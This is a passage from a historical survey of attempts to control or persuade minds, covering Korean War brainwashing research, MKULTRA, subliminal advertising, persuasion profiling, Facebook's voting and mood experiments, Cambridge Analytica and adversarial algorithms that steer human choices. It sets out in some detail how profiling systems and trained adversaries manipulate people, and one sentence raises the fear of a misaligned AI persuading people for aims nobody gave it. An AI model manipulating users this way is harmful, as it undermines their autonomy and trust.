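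The Party used similar methods on the whole population. It organised study groups of ten or twelve people in villages, schools and factories. Members could raise doubts about the official view, but everyone else then had to defend it, and the discussion went on until everyone agreed. Schein thought the Party had learned to persuade because it spent its early years as a weak guerrilla force that needed peasants to feed it and enemy deserters to join it.

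Schein called the method *coercive persuasion*. The coercion kept people from leaving, and the group then pressed them to change their beliefs. The captors did not need an especially strong message, because their prisoners could not leave or check it with a friend.

Even so, the method converted few Western prisoners. A US Army study classed about 15 per cent of its returning soldiers as collaborators of some kind and 5 per cent as active resisters. The other 80 per cent had mostly tried to stay out of trouble. Collaboration often meant signing a peace petition or making a broadcast, which a hungry prisoner could do without believing what it said.

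The 21 Americans who stayed behind were about one in 200 of those who survived captivity, and not all of them had become Communists. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and feared punishment at home. Clarence Adams, one of three Black soldiers in the group, said he wanted to escape racial discrimination. Most of the 21 later left China. More than 14,000 Chinese prisoners held by United Nations forces refused to return to China, but anti-Communist prisoners in the camps had beaten and threatened many who wanted to go back. A prisoner's choice of country is therefore weak evidence of what he believed.

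The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton looked for longer-lasting effects. In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist Party's term, and he later contacted many of the Westerners again. Most of the Westerners had been in prison, where they had falsely confessed to spying. Some had come to feel guilty, and a few still defended their captors when they reached Hong Kong. After months among people who thought differently, most had dropped the new beliefs, but many remained anxious or unsure of themselves. Lifton judged that the prison programme had largely failed to convert Westerners.

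These studies had no control groups, and lasting conversion may have been more common than they suggest. A returning soldier who admitted to Communist beliefs in the 1950s risked his career, so he had good reason to say he had only pretended. Lifton's Chinese subjects had all left for Hong Kong, so he could not interview those who stayed, who were the most likely to have been convinced. Schein found it hard to tell how many people inside China believed what they said. Visitors saw massive conformity, but the government punished anyone who did not conform.

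Still, the researchers broadly agreed that captors could make most people comply and a few believe, and that the beliefs tended to fade once the pressure stopped. The CIA knew this by 1956, when its paper *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* called brainwashing "an unfortunate term" and discouraged its uncritical use. But by then the CIA had spent several years looking for a mind-control technique of its own.

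### MKULTRA

The CIA's search began in 1950 with a project called BLUEBIRD, which it renamed ARTICHOKE the following year. Its aims included protecting American agents from hostile interrogation and finding out whether special interrogation techniques, which came to include hypnosis and drugs, could control a person. In April 1953 Richard Helms, a senior official in the CIA's clandestine service, proposed a secret fund for research on chemical and biological materials that alter behaviour. Allen Dulles, the director, approved it within days. The CIA named the programme MKULTRA and put a chemist, Sidney Gottlieb, in charge.

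Most public knowledge of the programme comes from Senate investigations, especially the hearing and documents in *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1977). One CIA officer recalled that reports of Soviet work on LSD had left his colleagues "literally terrified". But defence soon became a secondary aim. An ARTICHOKE memo had already set the goal of controlling people's activities and mental capacities "whether willing or not", which comes close to Vinge's definition of YGBM.

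MKULTRA paid for 149 subprojects. Of these, 56 dealt with the effects of drugs or alcohol, 23 with topics such as motivation, defectors and training, and nine with human behaviour, sleep and changes during psychotherapy. Eight studied hypnosis. Four drew on the skills of stage magicians, mainly to help agents slip drugs into people's drinks. There was also a study of extrasensory perception. The money, often sent through front organisations, reached at least 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities. Most of the researchers did not know that it came from the CIA.

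One CIA front, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, mostly funded ordinary social science, such as a study of Hungarian refugees. Its first president, Harold Wolff, had earlier helped to show that Communist interrogators had no secret scientific methods. The CIA hoped to develop such methods through the society.

### Drug tests on people who did not know

Some experiments used volunteers, though their consent could be questionable. At a federal prison for drug offenders in Lexington, Kentucky, researchers gave hallucinogens to addicted prisoners and rewarded them with the drugs they were addicted to.

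At least six subprojects tested drugs on people who did not know they were taking part. The CIA argued that tests on laboratory volunteers could not show how someone would react in a real operation. Officers of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics therefore gave LSD to unsuspecting people, some of them in CIA-funded apartments in New York and San Francisco that had two-way mirrors. The CIA's inspector general wrote that the subjects came from "all social levels, high and low, native American and foreign".

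The tests were also bad science. The observers were untrained and could rarely follow a subject beyond the first few hours, though some subjects were ill for days. Without a comparison group or proper follow-up, the CIA could learn that LSD made people behave oddly, but it could learn little about whether an agent could make them do or believe anything in particular.

The best-known victim, Frank Olson, was an Army scientist who worked on biological weapons. On 19 November 1953, at a retreat for Army and CIA researchers, Gottlieb's deputy put LSD in a bottle of Cointreau. Olson and several others drank it, and about twenty minutes later Gottlieb told them what they had drunk. Over the next few days Olson became paranoid and deeply depressed. The CIA sent him to Harold Abramson, an allergist who had worked with LSD but had no degree in psychiatry. On 28 November Olson fell to his death from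 a tenth-floor hotel window in New York. Dulles sent critical letters to Gottlieb and another official, but gave instructions that they be told the letters were not reprimands. The CIA did not tell Olson's family about the drug, and the tests on unwitting people continued for another ten years. His sons later argued that the CIA had murdered him.

### Cameron's "psychic driving"

The MKULTRA grant that came closest to funding an attempt to remake a person went to Donald Ewen Cameron, a prominent psychiatrist who directed the Allan Memorial Institute at McGill University in Montreal. The Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology gave him about $60,000 for his work between 1957 and 1960. Cameron had begun the work before the grant, as an attempt to cure mental illness, and he may never have known that the money came from the CIA.

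Cameron believed that he could break up a patient's disordered habits of thought and then build better ones. In the first stage, which he called "depatterning", he kept patients asleep with drugs for much of the day, often for weeks, and gave them far more electric shocks than psychiatrists normally used. Some patients no longer knew where they were or recognised their families. In the second stage, "psychic driving", he played them short recorded statements for many hours a day, sometimes through speakers in their pillows. A patient might hear the same statement hundreds of thousands of times. The first recordings usually dwelt on a patient's failings, and later ones described how she ought to behave.

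The first stage did destroy memories. After Cameron left, colleagues followed up his patients and found that about 60 per cent of those who answered had lasting amnesia, in some cases covering years before the treatment. There is no good evidence that the recordings replaced what the patients had lost with new beliefs. Many patients had come to the institute for fairly common problems such as anxiety or depression after childbirth. In 1988 the CIA paid $750,000 to settle a lawsuit by nine of them, and the Canadian government later compensated 77 others.

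Cameron had almost everything he could need to control a mind, including helpless subjects, unlimited repetition and months of time. If his results are a fair guide, damaging a mind is much easier than changing its beliefs in a chosen way. A treatment that erases much of what a person knows leaves little for a new belief to connect to.

### The destroyed files and the 1977 hearing

In January 1973 Gottlieb had the MKULTRA files destroyed, on orders from Helms, who was by then director of the CIA. Seven boxes survived because someone had stored them with old budget records. A CIA employee found them in 1977 while answering a Freedom of Information request. The boxes contained mostly invoices and approvals for payments, with a few research proposals.

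At the Senate hearing on 3 August 1977, Senator Walter Huddleston asked whether the experiments had produced few useful results, and Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, replied that this was "basically correct". John Gittinger, a psychologist who had worked for the CIA for 26 years, testified that by about 1962 he was satisfied that brainwashing with drugs or other exotic devices "did not exist". Interrogators got their results from isolation, prolonged stress and questioning, as Hinkle and Wolff had reported in 1956. Gittinger complained that *The Manchurian Candidate*, a film about a brainwashed assassin, had "made something impossible look plausible".

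Sources conflict on whether the CIA ever used its drugs in operations. Frank Laubinger, a CIA official, told the senators that he knew of no drug from the programme that had reached operational use. But according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the inspector general found in 1957 that the CIA had developed six drugs for operations and used them on 33 people. The committee said the number had grown substantially by 1963. Three of the drugs could discredit or disable someone and gave "a measure of control" over what he did. An agent could presumably use such a drug to make a politician talk incoherently at a dinner, but could not choose the politician's opinions with it.

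Because the files were lost, nobody can reconstruct the doses, find most of the subjects, or say how many suffered lasting harm. Turner had "no idea" how many people the CIA had drugged in the apartments, and the purpose of three subprojects is unknown. Some files may never have existed, since the inspector general noted in 1963 that the staff kept no records of how they planned and approved tests.

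Although the witnesses had reasons to play the programme down, the CIA probably did not find a reliable way to control minds and then burn the proof. It stopped the tests on unwitting people after the 1963 inspection and cut the budget each year until the work ended, which it would hardly have done if the work had succeeded.

### Delgado and the bull

José Delgado, a Spanish-born physiologist, tried to control behavior more directly, by stimulating the brain. He worked at Yale, where Hovland and Milgram ran their experiments, and developed electrodes that he could implant in a brain and operate by radio. In 1963 he stepped into a bullring on a ranch near Córdoba with a fighting bull that had the electrodes in its brain. When the bull charged, he pressed a button, and the animal stopped a short distance away and turned aside. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page in 1965.

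Delgado thought he had inhibited the bull's aggression. Critics such as the psychologist Elliot Valenstein pointed out that the electrode was in or near the caudate nucleus, a region that helps control movement. The current may have forced the bull to stop and turn without making it any less angry. A bull cannot report how it feels, so the demonstration could not settle the question, and it showed nothing about beliefs.

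Delgado's work with human patients, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, is more relevant. One man turned his head and body whenever Delgado stimulated a certain spot. When asked what he was doing, he gave a different reason each time, such as looking for his slippers or having heard a noise. The current produced only the movement, and the patient supplied a false belief about why he moved. In two women with epilepsy, stimulating the temporal lobe produced sudden affection for their interviewer, which ended soon after the current did.

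The women's reaction is the closest parallel in this period to Vaz's craving for nougats, since somebody caused the desire by pressing a button. But Delgado found these effects by trying different spots in different brains. He could not have chosen a political opinion and looked up where to put the electrode. He wrote that stimulation could not replace one personality with another or turn people into robots. Since then, researchers have learned to drive particular brain responses with images alone, though these responses are also very different from beliefs.

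### Vicary's popcorn experiment

Subliminal advertising was meant to influence people without prisons, drugs or surgery, using messages too brief or faint to notice. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, the market researcher James Vicary called a press conference on 12 September 1957 to announce that he had tested such messages in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said that for six weeks that summer he had flashed the slogans "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic*.

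According to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, Vicary claimed that flashing messages for 1/3,000 of a second raised popcorn sales by 57.5 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 per cent. Stuart Rogers's *How a Publicity Blitz Created the Myth of Subliminal Advertising* (1992) quotes a press release in which Vicary said that 45,699 people had seen the two messages on alternate nights, which would be nearly 1,100 people a day. Other accounts give slightly different figures for popcorn, or a flash nine times as long. Nobody can check which is right, because Vicary never published the experiment in a scientific journal.

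Vicary also reported no control group, so hot weather or a hungrier crowd could explain the rise. Because the messages alternated, he could have made a fair comparison of popcorn sales on popcorn nights and on Coca-Cola nights, but he publicised only the overall increases.

Others soon tried the technique and found no effect. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Telephone now" 352 times during a television programme, and calls did not increase. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, almost 500 wrote in and none got it right. Nearly half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, probably because they had read news stories about Vicary.

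The CIA also looked into the technique. Richard Gafford, writing for the agency's staff in *The Operational Potential of Subliminal Perception*, judged its practical use "exceedingly limited". The dimmest or briefest message a person can notice varies between people, and from day to day in the same person. A message faint enough to escape everyone's notice will therefore fail to reach many people at all. Even a message that gets through needs an existing motive to act on, and it may trigger the wrong one. Gafford's best objection was that someone who feels an odd urge to hand over secret papers will still notice what he is about to do, and can refuse.

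The public lost interest more slowly. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* reports that the American television networks banned subliminal advertisements in June 1958. The European Union now bans some subliminal uses of AI. In 1962 Vicary told the trade magazine *Advertising Age* that the technique had been a gimmick. Discover's *Whatever Happened to Subliminal Advertising* reports that he also admitted his data were "too small to be meaningful". Later researchers generally treat the experiment as a hoax, although Vicary did not quite confess to fraud.

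### Modern tests of subliminal messages

Psychologists went on testing subliminal advertising with proper controls. In 1996 Charles Trappey pooled the earlier studies of its effect on consumer choice and found a correlation of about 0.06, which means that exposure to the hidden message accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in what people chose.

Karremans, Stroebe and Claus suspected that earlier researchers had missed an effect by testing people who had no use for the product. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (2006), they flashed the name of a soft drink, Lipton Ice, while participants worked on a visual task, then offered them a choice between Lipton Ice and mineral water. In a second experiment they made some participants thirsty with salty sweets. The hidden name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were already thirsty. Bermeitinger and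 colleagues saw the same pattern in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (2009), which tested a product that is supposed to improve concentration. Only tired participants consumed more of the brand whose logo they had unknowingly seen.

If these results are right, a subliminal message can nudge someone who already wants a drink towards one brand, but it cannot make people thirsty. Neither experiment tested whether such a message could make people believe something.

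Subliminal messages may not even nudge people's choices. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* (2024) found hints of an effect on drink choices in an experiment with 230 people, but no effect in a second experiment with 146 people who were all made as thirsty as possible. In a famous related experiment from the 1990s, students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that researchers who announced their methods in advance mostly failed to repeat such results.

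When the nudge does appear, people may be able to block it. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues flashed the name of a drink for 17 milliseconds and then asked students to choose between two brands. The name influenced thirsty students who had not been warned about it, but not those who had been told to expect a subliminal message, even though they could not see it either.

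## Persuasion as an engineering goal: computers, platforms and targeting, 1996 to 2018

Software can react to each user, unlike Vicary's cinema slogans, which were the same for everyone, if he ever flashed them. In the 1990s B. J. Fogg, a doctoral student at Stanford, began testing whether this made computers persuasive. He called the subject *captology*, from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg (1997) presented the word as new in *Captology*, at the main conference on how people use computers. Smith, in an article also called *Captology*, dates the word to 1996.

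The date is within a year or two of the one in Vinge's novel, about 1995, but the goal is less similar. Fogg's early examples included a CD-ROM that encouraged children to eat fruit and vegetables, and a pocket organiser that helped students manage their money. *Persuasive Computing* (Fogg, Bedichevsky and Tester, 1998) reported that just over 40 people came to a follow-up meeting. But about half of them worked in industry, and they had come to discuss designing software to change people's attitudes.

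### Fogg's captology

In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to change or reinforce what people do, feel or think. An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Fogg thought that computers have no intentions of their own and get them from people, such as the designer of a health game, a mother who gives her son an organiser, or a dieter who buys a calorie counter to change his own habits. This definition leaves out a machine that persuades people for purposes nobody gave it. Many researchers now fear such persuasion from a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

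Fogg thought a computer could persuade in three ways. As a tool, it makes an action easier or gives people useful information, like a heart-rate monitor that beeps when a runner slows down. As a medium, it lets people experience something without risk, like a museum exhibit in San Francisco where visitors made imaginary sexual choices and saw how these affected their chances of catching HIV. It can also act as a companion, like a cartoon character on a CD-ROM about fruit and vegetables who praised children for eating well.

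Fogg's colleagues found the companion role the hardest to accept. He and his supervisor, Clifford Nass, had students play a guessing game on a computer that displayed praise to some of them. Even students who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played enjoyed the game more, and thought they had played better, than students who got neutral feedback. According to MIT Technology Review (2010), flattery also made people willing to do more work. When Fogg presented such results at a conference, some listeners told him that computers weren't supposed to do this, and others suspected a flaw in the experiments.

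He advised other researchers to measure behaviour, because it is harder to change than attitudes and can be observed without relying on people's own reports. But much of the later research on AI persuasion has relied on such reports.

### Persistence, scale and data

Fogg's 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* listed six advantages that computers have over human persuaders. Three matter most here. Computers are persistent, so a program can ask a user every day for years to register, long after a salesman would have given up. They can also handle huge amounts of data, including a record of everything a user has bought or ignored. And software scales, so once a program persuades one person, copies of it can try the same approach on millions more. The other three advantages are anonymity, the ability to combine text, sound and pictures, and being present almost anywhere.

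These make it easy to send many messages and find out which ones work, but they don't make any single message more convincing. Until 2003, Fogg believed that the best human persuaders would always beat the best computers. He later changed his mind, at least for some situations, he said in Affective Design's *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*. Websites could now record which tactic had worked on which customer. If a customer bought one book because it was new and another because a friend had recommended it, the shop could store both facts and use them the next time. Fogg called such a record a persuasion profile and thought companies were already building them, although the companies he asked denied it.

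Fogg worried about this early on. In 2006, the year *Rainbows End* came out, the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab, which he founded, made a video to warn the US Federal Trade Commission about persuasive technology, including the use of persuasion profiles in politics. Fogg's critics thought he had not gone far enough. In Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology*, the researcher Knowles complained that computer scientists had hardly asked whether their "persuasion" was really manipulation.

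By the mid-2010s, companies had built businesses on computer-based persuasion. MIT Technology Review's *Technology and Persuasion* describes GSN Games, which made free mobile games and earned money from advertisements and virtual goods. The company could use how often and how hard players pressed the screen to predict when they were about to get bored, and it offered them another game before they did. It wanted to keep them playing and did not need to change their opinions.

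### Persuasion profiling

Most personalised software chooses what to offer, such as a thriller for someone who reads thrillers. *Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2010) discussed systems that keep the goal fixed and choose how to argue for it. An exercise app might quote a doctor to one user and tell another that thousands of people have already gone running.

The reason is that people respond very differently to the same tactic. In *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012), the same two researchers asked students to rate science-fiction novels that came with various recommendations, such as a claim that over a million copies had been sold. The tactics worked on average, but for many students the estimated effect was negative. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) summarises this work and says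 that an appeal to authority may put off up to 35 per cent of people.

Kaptein and van Halteren describe how a system can find the right tactic for each person:

1. Identify the user, for example by a login or a cookie. The system needs no name, only a way to recognise the same person again.
2. Prepare several messages that ask for the same thing but use different tactics.
3. Send one of them.
4. Check whether the user did what the message asked.
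5. Update the estimate of how well that tactic works on that user.
6. Choose the next message with the help of the new estimates, and repeat.

The fifth step has to deal with a shortage of data, since one ignored email says little about a person. The system therefore combines the user's own record with everyone else's:

estimate = (k + M × μ) / (n + M)

Here *n* is the number of times the user has received the tactic, *k* is the number of times it worked, and μ is its average success rate among other people. That average gets as much weight as *M* messages to this user would. Suppose a tactic works 70 per cent of the time on others and *M* is 10. For a new user the estimate is 70 per cent. If the tactic then works on her only 3 times out of 10, the estimate falls to (3 + 7) / 20, or 50 per cent. After 27 successes in 90 attempts, it is 34 per cent, and by then it depends almost entirely on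 her own record.

To choose the next message, the system draws a random number from each tactic's range of plausible success rates and uses the tactic with the highest draw. A tactic with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and the system keeps testing it. As data build up, the ranges narrow and the system chooses the best tactic nearly every time. If it always chose the tactic with the highest estimated success rate, one lucky success could make it settle on the wrong tactic.

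Kaptein and van Halteren tried this for six months in 2011 on 1,129 users of a commercial exercise programme. The users wore activity monitors and had to connect them to a computer to upload their data. Those who forgot received an email, which counted as a success if they uploaded within 24 hours of opening it. The researchers randomly divided the users into four groups.

| Emails the group received | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
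|---|---|---|
| The standard reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| An appeal to authority, the best tactic in a pretest | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| A tactic chosen at random each time | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| A tactic chosen by the profiling system | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The standard reminder, which used no persuasion tactic, had the highest success rate. All the emails became less effective with repetition, but in the researchers' model the profiled ones lost their effect more slowly than the standard reminder or the appeal to authority. The profiled emails did not clearly beat those with randomly chosen tactics, so users may have been less bored because the wording varied. The differences in dropout could also be due to chance.

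This is a weak result, though the users received only about nine reminders each, which gave the system little to learn from. Kaptein and Eckles were more concerned about what would happen if profiling worked well. A profile built for one goal can be used for another, so a company that learned from exercise emails that a customer defers to experts could use that fact to sell her insurance, or sell it to a political party. Profiling also resembles manipulation in that, as they pointed out, it generally works worse when the system's owner tells people about it.

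### Facebook's voting message

Social networks could run far larger experiments than Hovland's wartime team had. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on voting that included every adult user in the United States who visited the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how users were divided into three groups. About 60 million people saw a notice that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, a button to click if they had voted, and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the notice without the pictures, and a control group of 613,000 saw no notice.

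The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. The notice with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no notice, or about one extra voter for every 256 people. The margin of error was about a third of a point either way, so the true effect could have been close to zero or nearly twice as large. The notice without faces had no measurable effect.

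The faces raised the share of people who clicked "I Voted" by about two points, five times their effect on actual voting. Most of the extra clicks probably came from people who would have voted anyway and now wanted their friends to know, or who had not voted at all. If Facebook had counted only clicks, it would have greatly overestimated the notice's effect on voting.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the notice brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 who were close friends of people who saw it. The second number is less certain because they multiplied a tiny effect per friend by a very large number of friendships. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). After adjusting for whether people had voted before, they found a 0.24-point rise in turnout, and they estimated 270,000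 extra votes in total.

The effect on each person is small, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that Facebook could show such a notice only to people likely to support its preferred candidate, and so change the result of a close election without changing anyone's opinion. Neither experiment targeted the notice this way or tested whether it could change whom people voted for.

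### The emotional contagion study

Adam Kramer of Facebook, who had also worked on the voting experiment, and two Cornell researchers next tested whether the site could affect its users' moods. For one week in January 2012, they hid some friends' posts from 689,003 users. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. For each group, they hid a similar share of posts at random from a control group. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

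People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word per thousand (0.1 percentage points) and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction, by similarly small amounts. With so many participants, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody reading a single user's posts would have noticed the change. A word count is also a poor measure of mood, since someone whose friends all seem miserable may keep her good news to herself.

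When the study came out in June 2014, it caused an outcry, mostly because Facebook had not asked the users for permission. Kramer and his co-authors argued that everyone had consented by accepting the site's data policy. The journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the usual rules for research on people, but might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent. Unlike the volunteers in most persuasion experiments, these users did not know they were taking part in one, but Facebook still affected them, though only very slightly.

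### Personality-matched advertisements

In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues showed that software could predict personality traits from the pages a person had "liked" on Facebook. Such predictions would let an advertiser match a message to someone's character without giving them a questionnaire. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tried this in advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people (*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, 2017).

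Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted users by likes that tend to go with a trait. Fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, are more introverted than average. The researchers made one set of advertisements for a beauty retailer aimed at extraverts, with pictures of women dancing and a slogan about being watched, and a quieter set aimed at introverts. They showed both sets to both audiences. People who saw advertisements matched to their personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something as those who saw mismatched ones. Matching advertisements to people's openness to new experiences in a second campaign, for a crossword app, raised installations by about 30 per cent.

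The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Matching raised purchases from roughly 1.0 to 1.5 per 10,000 people, or one extra sale for every 20,000. That might be worthwhile for a retailer if the advertisements were cheap enough, but it is far below the reach that irresistible persuasion would need.

Dean Eckles, who had worked on persuasion profiling with Kaptein, published a more serious objection in 2018 with Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson. Facebook's software predicts who will respond to each advertisement and shows it mainly to them, so it did not deliver these advertisements at random. Within the extraverted audience, it may have shown the dancing advertisement to keen buyers of make-up and the quiet one to other people. The two groups would then have bought different amounts even if matching advertisements to personality made no difference.

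Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, because Facebook's software would have had to favour the matched advertisement in both audiences and in more than one campaign. This reply is reasonable, but it cannot replace random assignment, and the size of the effect remains uncertain. Researchers have since tested matching with messages that language models write for each person.

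### Cambridge Analytica

The British company Cambridge Analytica was already selling a similar service to politicians. It had worked for Ted Cruz in the Republican primaries and by September 2016 was working for Donald Trump. That month its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience in New York that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and had four or five thousand pieces of data on each of them. Kosinski never worked for the company, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

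Some of the data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. He offered a personality test through a Facebook app, which about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also allowed apps to collect information about users' friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Newspapers reported the data collection in March 2018, and Cambridge Analytica closed two months later.

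The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that the company had obtained data by deceiving people. The British Information Commissioner, whose staff had seized the company's computers, reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly well-known ones using widely available software. The commissioner thought the claim about thousands of pieces of data was probably exaggerated, and found that some employees had privately doubted how well the models worked. Company executives had admitted in 2017 that they did not use personality profiles in the Trump campaign. Kogan said his predictions were six times more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than to get them all right, though by then he had good reason to make his work sound harmless.

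These investigations were mainly about privacy, and none measured whether the company's advertisements had changed any votes, which would have required a control group. Like Vicary, Nix made his most impressive claims to potential customers and published no experiment to support them.

### Forty-nine field experiments on campaign contact

Other campaigns did use control groups. In a typical field experiment, a campaign chooses some voters at random, then visits them, phones them or sends them leaflets. Researchers later ask these voters and a control group whom they support. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments from the United States and added nine of their own. Their best estimate was that such contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

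This agrees with what Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found in Erie County in 1940, although their study had no control group. Kalla and Broockman suggested that in a general election most voters can already learn what they want to know from the party label. By the last weeks, voters have also heard most of the arguments, so one more leaflet adds little.

Contact from campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and referendums, where party labels can't guide their choice. In general elections, contact months before the vote sometimes changed opinions, but the effect faded by election day. A campaign could also succeed if it found voters who disagreed with a candidate on an important issue and did not know it. In Oregon in 2008, for example, one group identified voters who supported abortion rights and told them that their Republican senator did not.

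The estimate of zero is an average, and it is best supported for visits, phone calls and post. Few of the experiments tested television or online advertisements, so Kalla and Broockman could not rule out small effects there. They did not claim that campaigns are useless, since a campaign can still win by getting its own supporters to vote. Facebook's experiments found an effect on turnout. Later experiments in which chatbots discussed candidates with voters have found larger shifts than leaflets and phone calls produced.

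Broockman and Kalla had themselves shown in 2016 that a conversation can change a strongly held attitude. Canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes with each voter. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to compare it with the experience of transgender people. These voters became less prejudiced than a control group who had talked about recycling, and the difference lasted at least three months. But the method is slow, because each canvasser can hold only a few such conversations in an evening.

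### Project Debater

A machine that could hold that kind of conversation would not have this limit. Before language models became dominant, the most ambitious attempt to build a machine that could argue was IBM's Project Debater. Noam Slonim, a researcher at IBM's laboratory in Israel, proposed it in 2011, and IBM first showed it to the public in June 2018.

Project Debater consisted of many components. Given a topic, it searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a relevant claim or gave evidence for one. Other components sorted the sentences into those for and against, removed repetitions, grouped the rest into themes and arranged them into a four-minute speech. To prepare a rebuttal, the system listed points that an opponent might make, checked which of them came up in the opponent's speech, and looked for an answer to each. It also had a collection of general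 arguments written by people, such as the argument that banning a product creates a black market.

In February 2019 Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, in San Francisco and argued that governments should subsidise preschools. Before the debate, 79 per cent of the audience agreed with the machine's side and 13 per cent disagreed. Afterwards 62 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed, so Natarajan had clearly won. The comparison was a little unfair to the machine, because it could win over only about a fifth of the audience, while Natarajan could win over about four-fifths. More people said that the machine had added to their knowledge than said that Natarajan had.

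Three days later, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word in text from the web. It had no component for finding evidence and no collection of arguments. One of the samples published with the announcement was a short, angry essay about why recycling is bad for the world.

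## Experiments that steer perception and choice without argument, since 2018

Project Debater and GPT-2 worked with words. From 2018, other researchers used machine learning to influence people without argument, which is closer to Vaz's pattern of intersecting lines. Their experiments came only a few years after the laboratory date in Vinge's fictional history (about 2015), but they changed much simpler things, such as which button people pressed, what they saw in a briefly flashed picture, or how strongly a part of the brain responded.

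### Fitting a model and searching it

Most of these experiments use the same method:

1. Record how people, or some of their neurons, respond to many ordinary inputs, and fit a model that predicts the response to a new input.
2. Choose a target response, and have a computer search for an input that should produce it according to the model.
3. Show that input to real subjects and measure how they respond.

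The researchers need the model because the search may take hundreds of thousands of attempts, more than any volunteer would sit through. If the model is a neural network, the search is also efficient, because the computer can calculate how a slight change in the brightness of each pixel would affect the model's output. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that brings the output closer to what the researchers want, and repeats the process.

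A search like this tends to find inputs unlike anything in the data used to build the model, and the model's predictions may be wrong for them. Only the test on real subjects can show whether the researchers have found a weakness in people or just an error in their model.

Researchers can do without a model when they can measure the response directly and quickly. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, researchers implanted electrodes in monkeys' visual cortex and scored each picture by how fast a chosen neuron fired. Software used the scores to generate the next batch of pictures, and the process repeated. Nobody can do this with opinions, because finding out what someone thinks takes far longer than counting a neuron's signals.

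### Steering choices with rigged rewards

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) applied the method to simple games. In one, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It was designed to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

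The researchers trained a model of human players on data from 484 people who had played without this adversary. They then let the adversary play against the model many times and gave it credit whenever the model chose the target square. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, those people chose the target square 70 per cent of the time. The two squares had the same number of rewards, and people indifferent between them would have chosen the target 50 per cent of the time.

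The adversary usually started by rewarding the target square until the player settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw most of them. Some players tried the other square, got nothing, and went straight back. For these players, the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after they left it.

These players chose reasonably given what they had seen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of them chose the target square 70 times and found 22 of its rewards, and chose the other square 30 times and found 3. In her experience, the target square gave a reward 31 per cent of the time and the other only 10 per cent, so she was right to prefer it on the evidence she had. The adversary manipulated her by controlling that evidence, without interfering with her judgment.

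The other two games produced less striking results. In a test of attention, participants had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it put more of the rare ones towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 participants who faced the adversary averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

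In the third game, which was about trust, a participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to repay. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. They also trained a version to make both sides' earnings equal, and that worked too.

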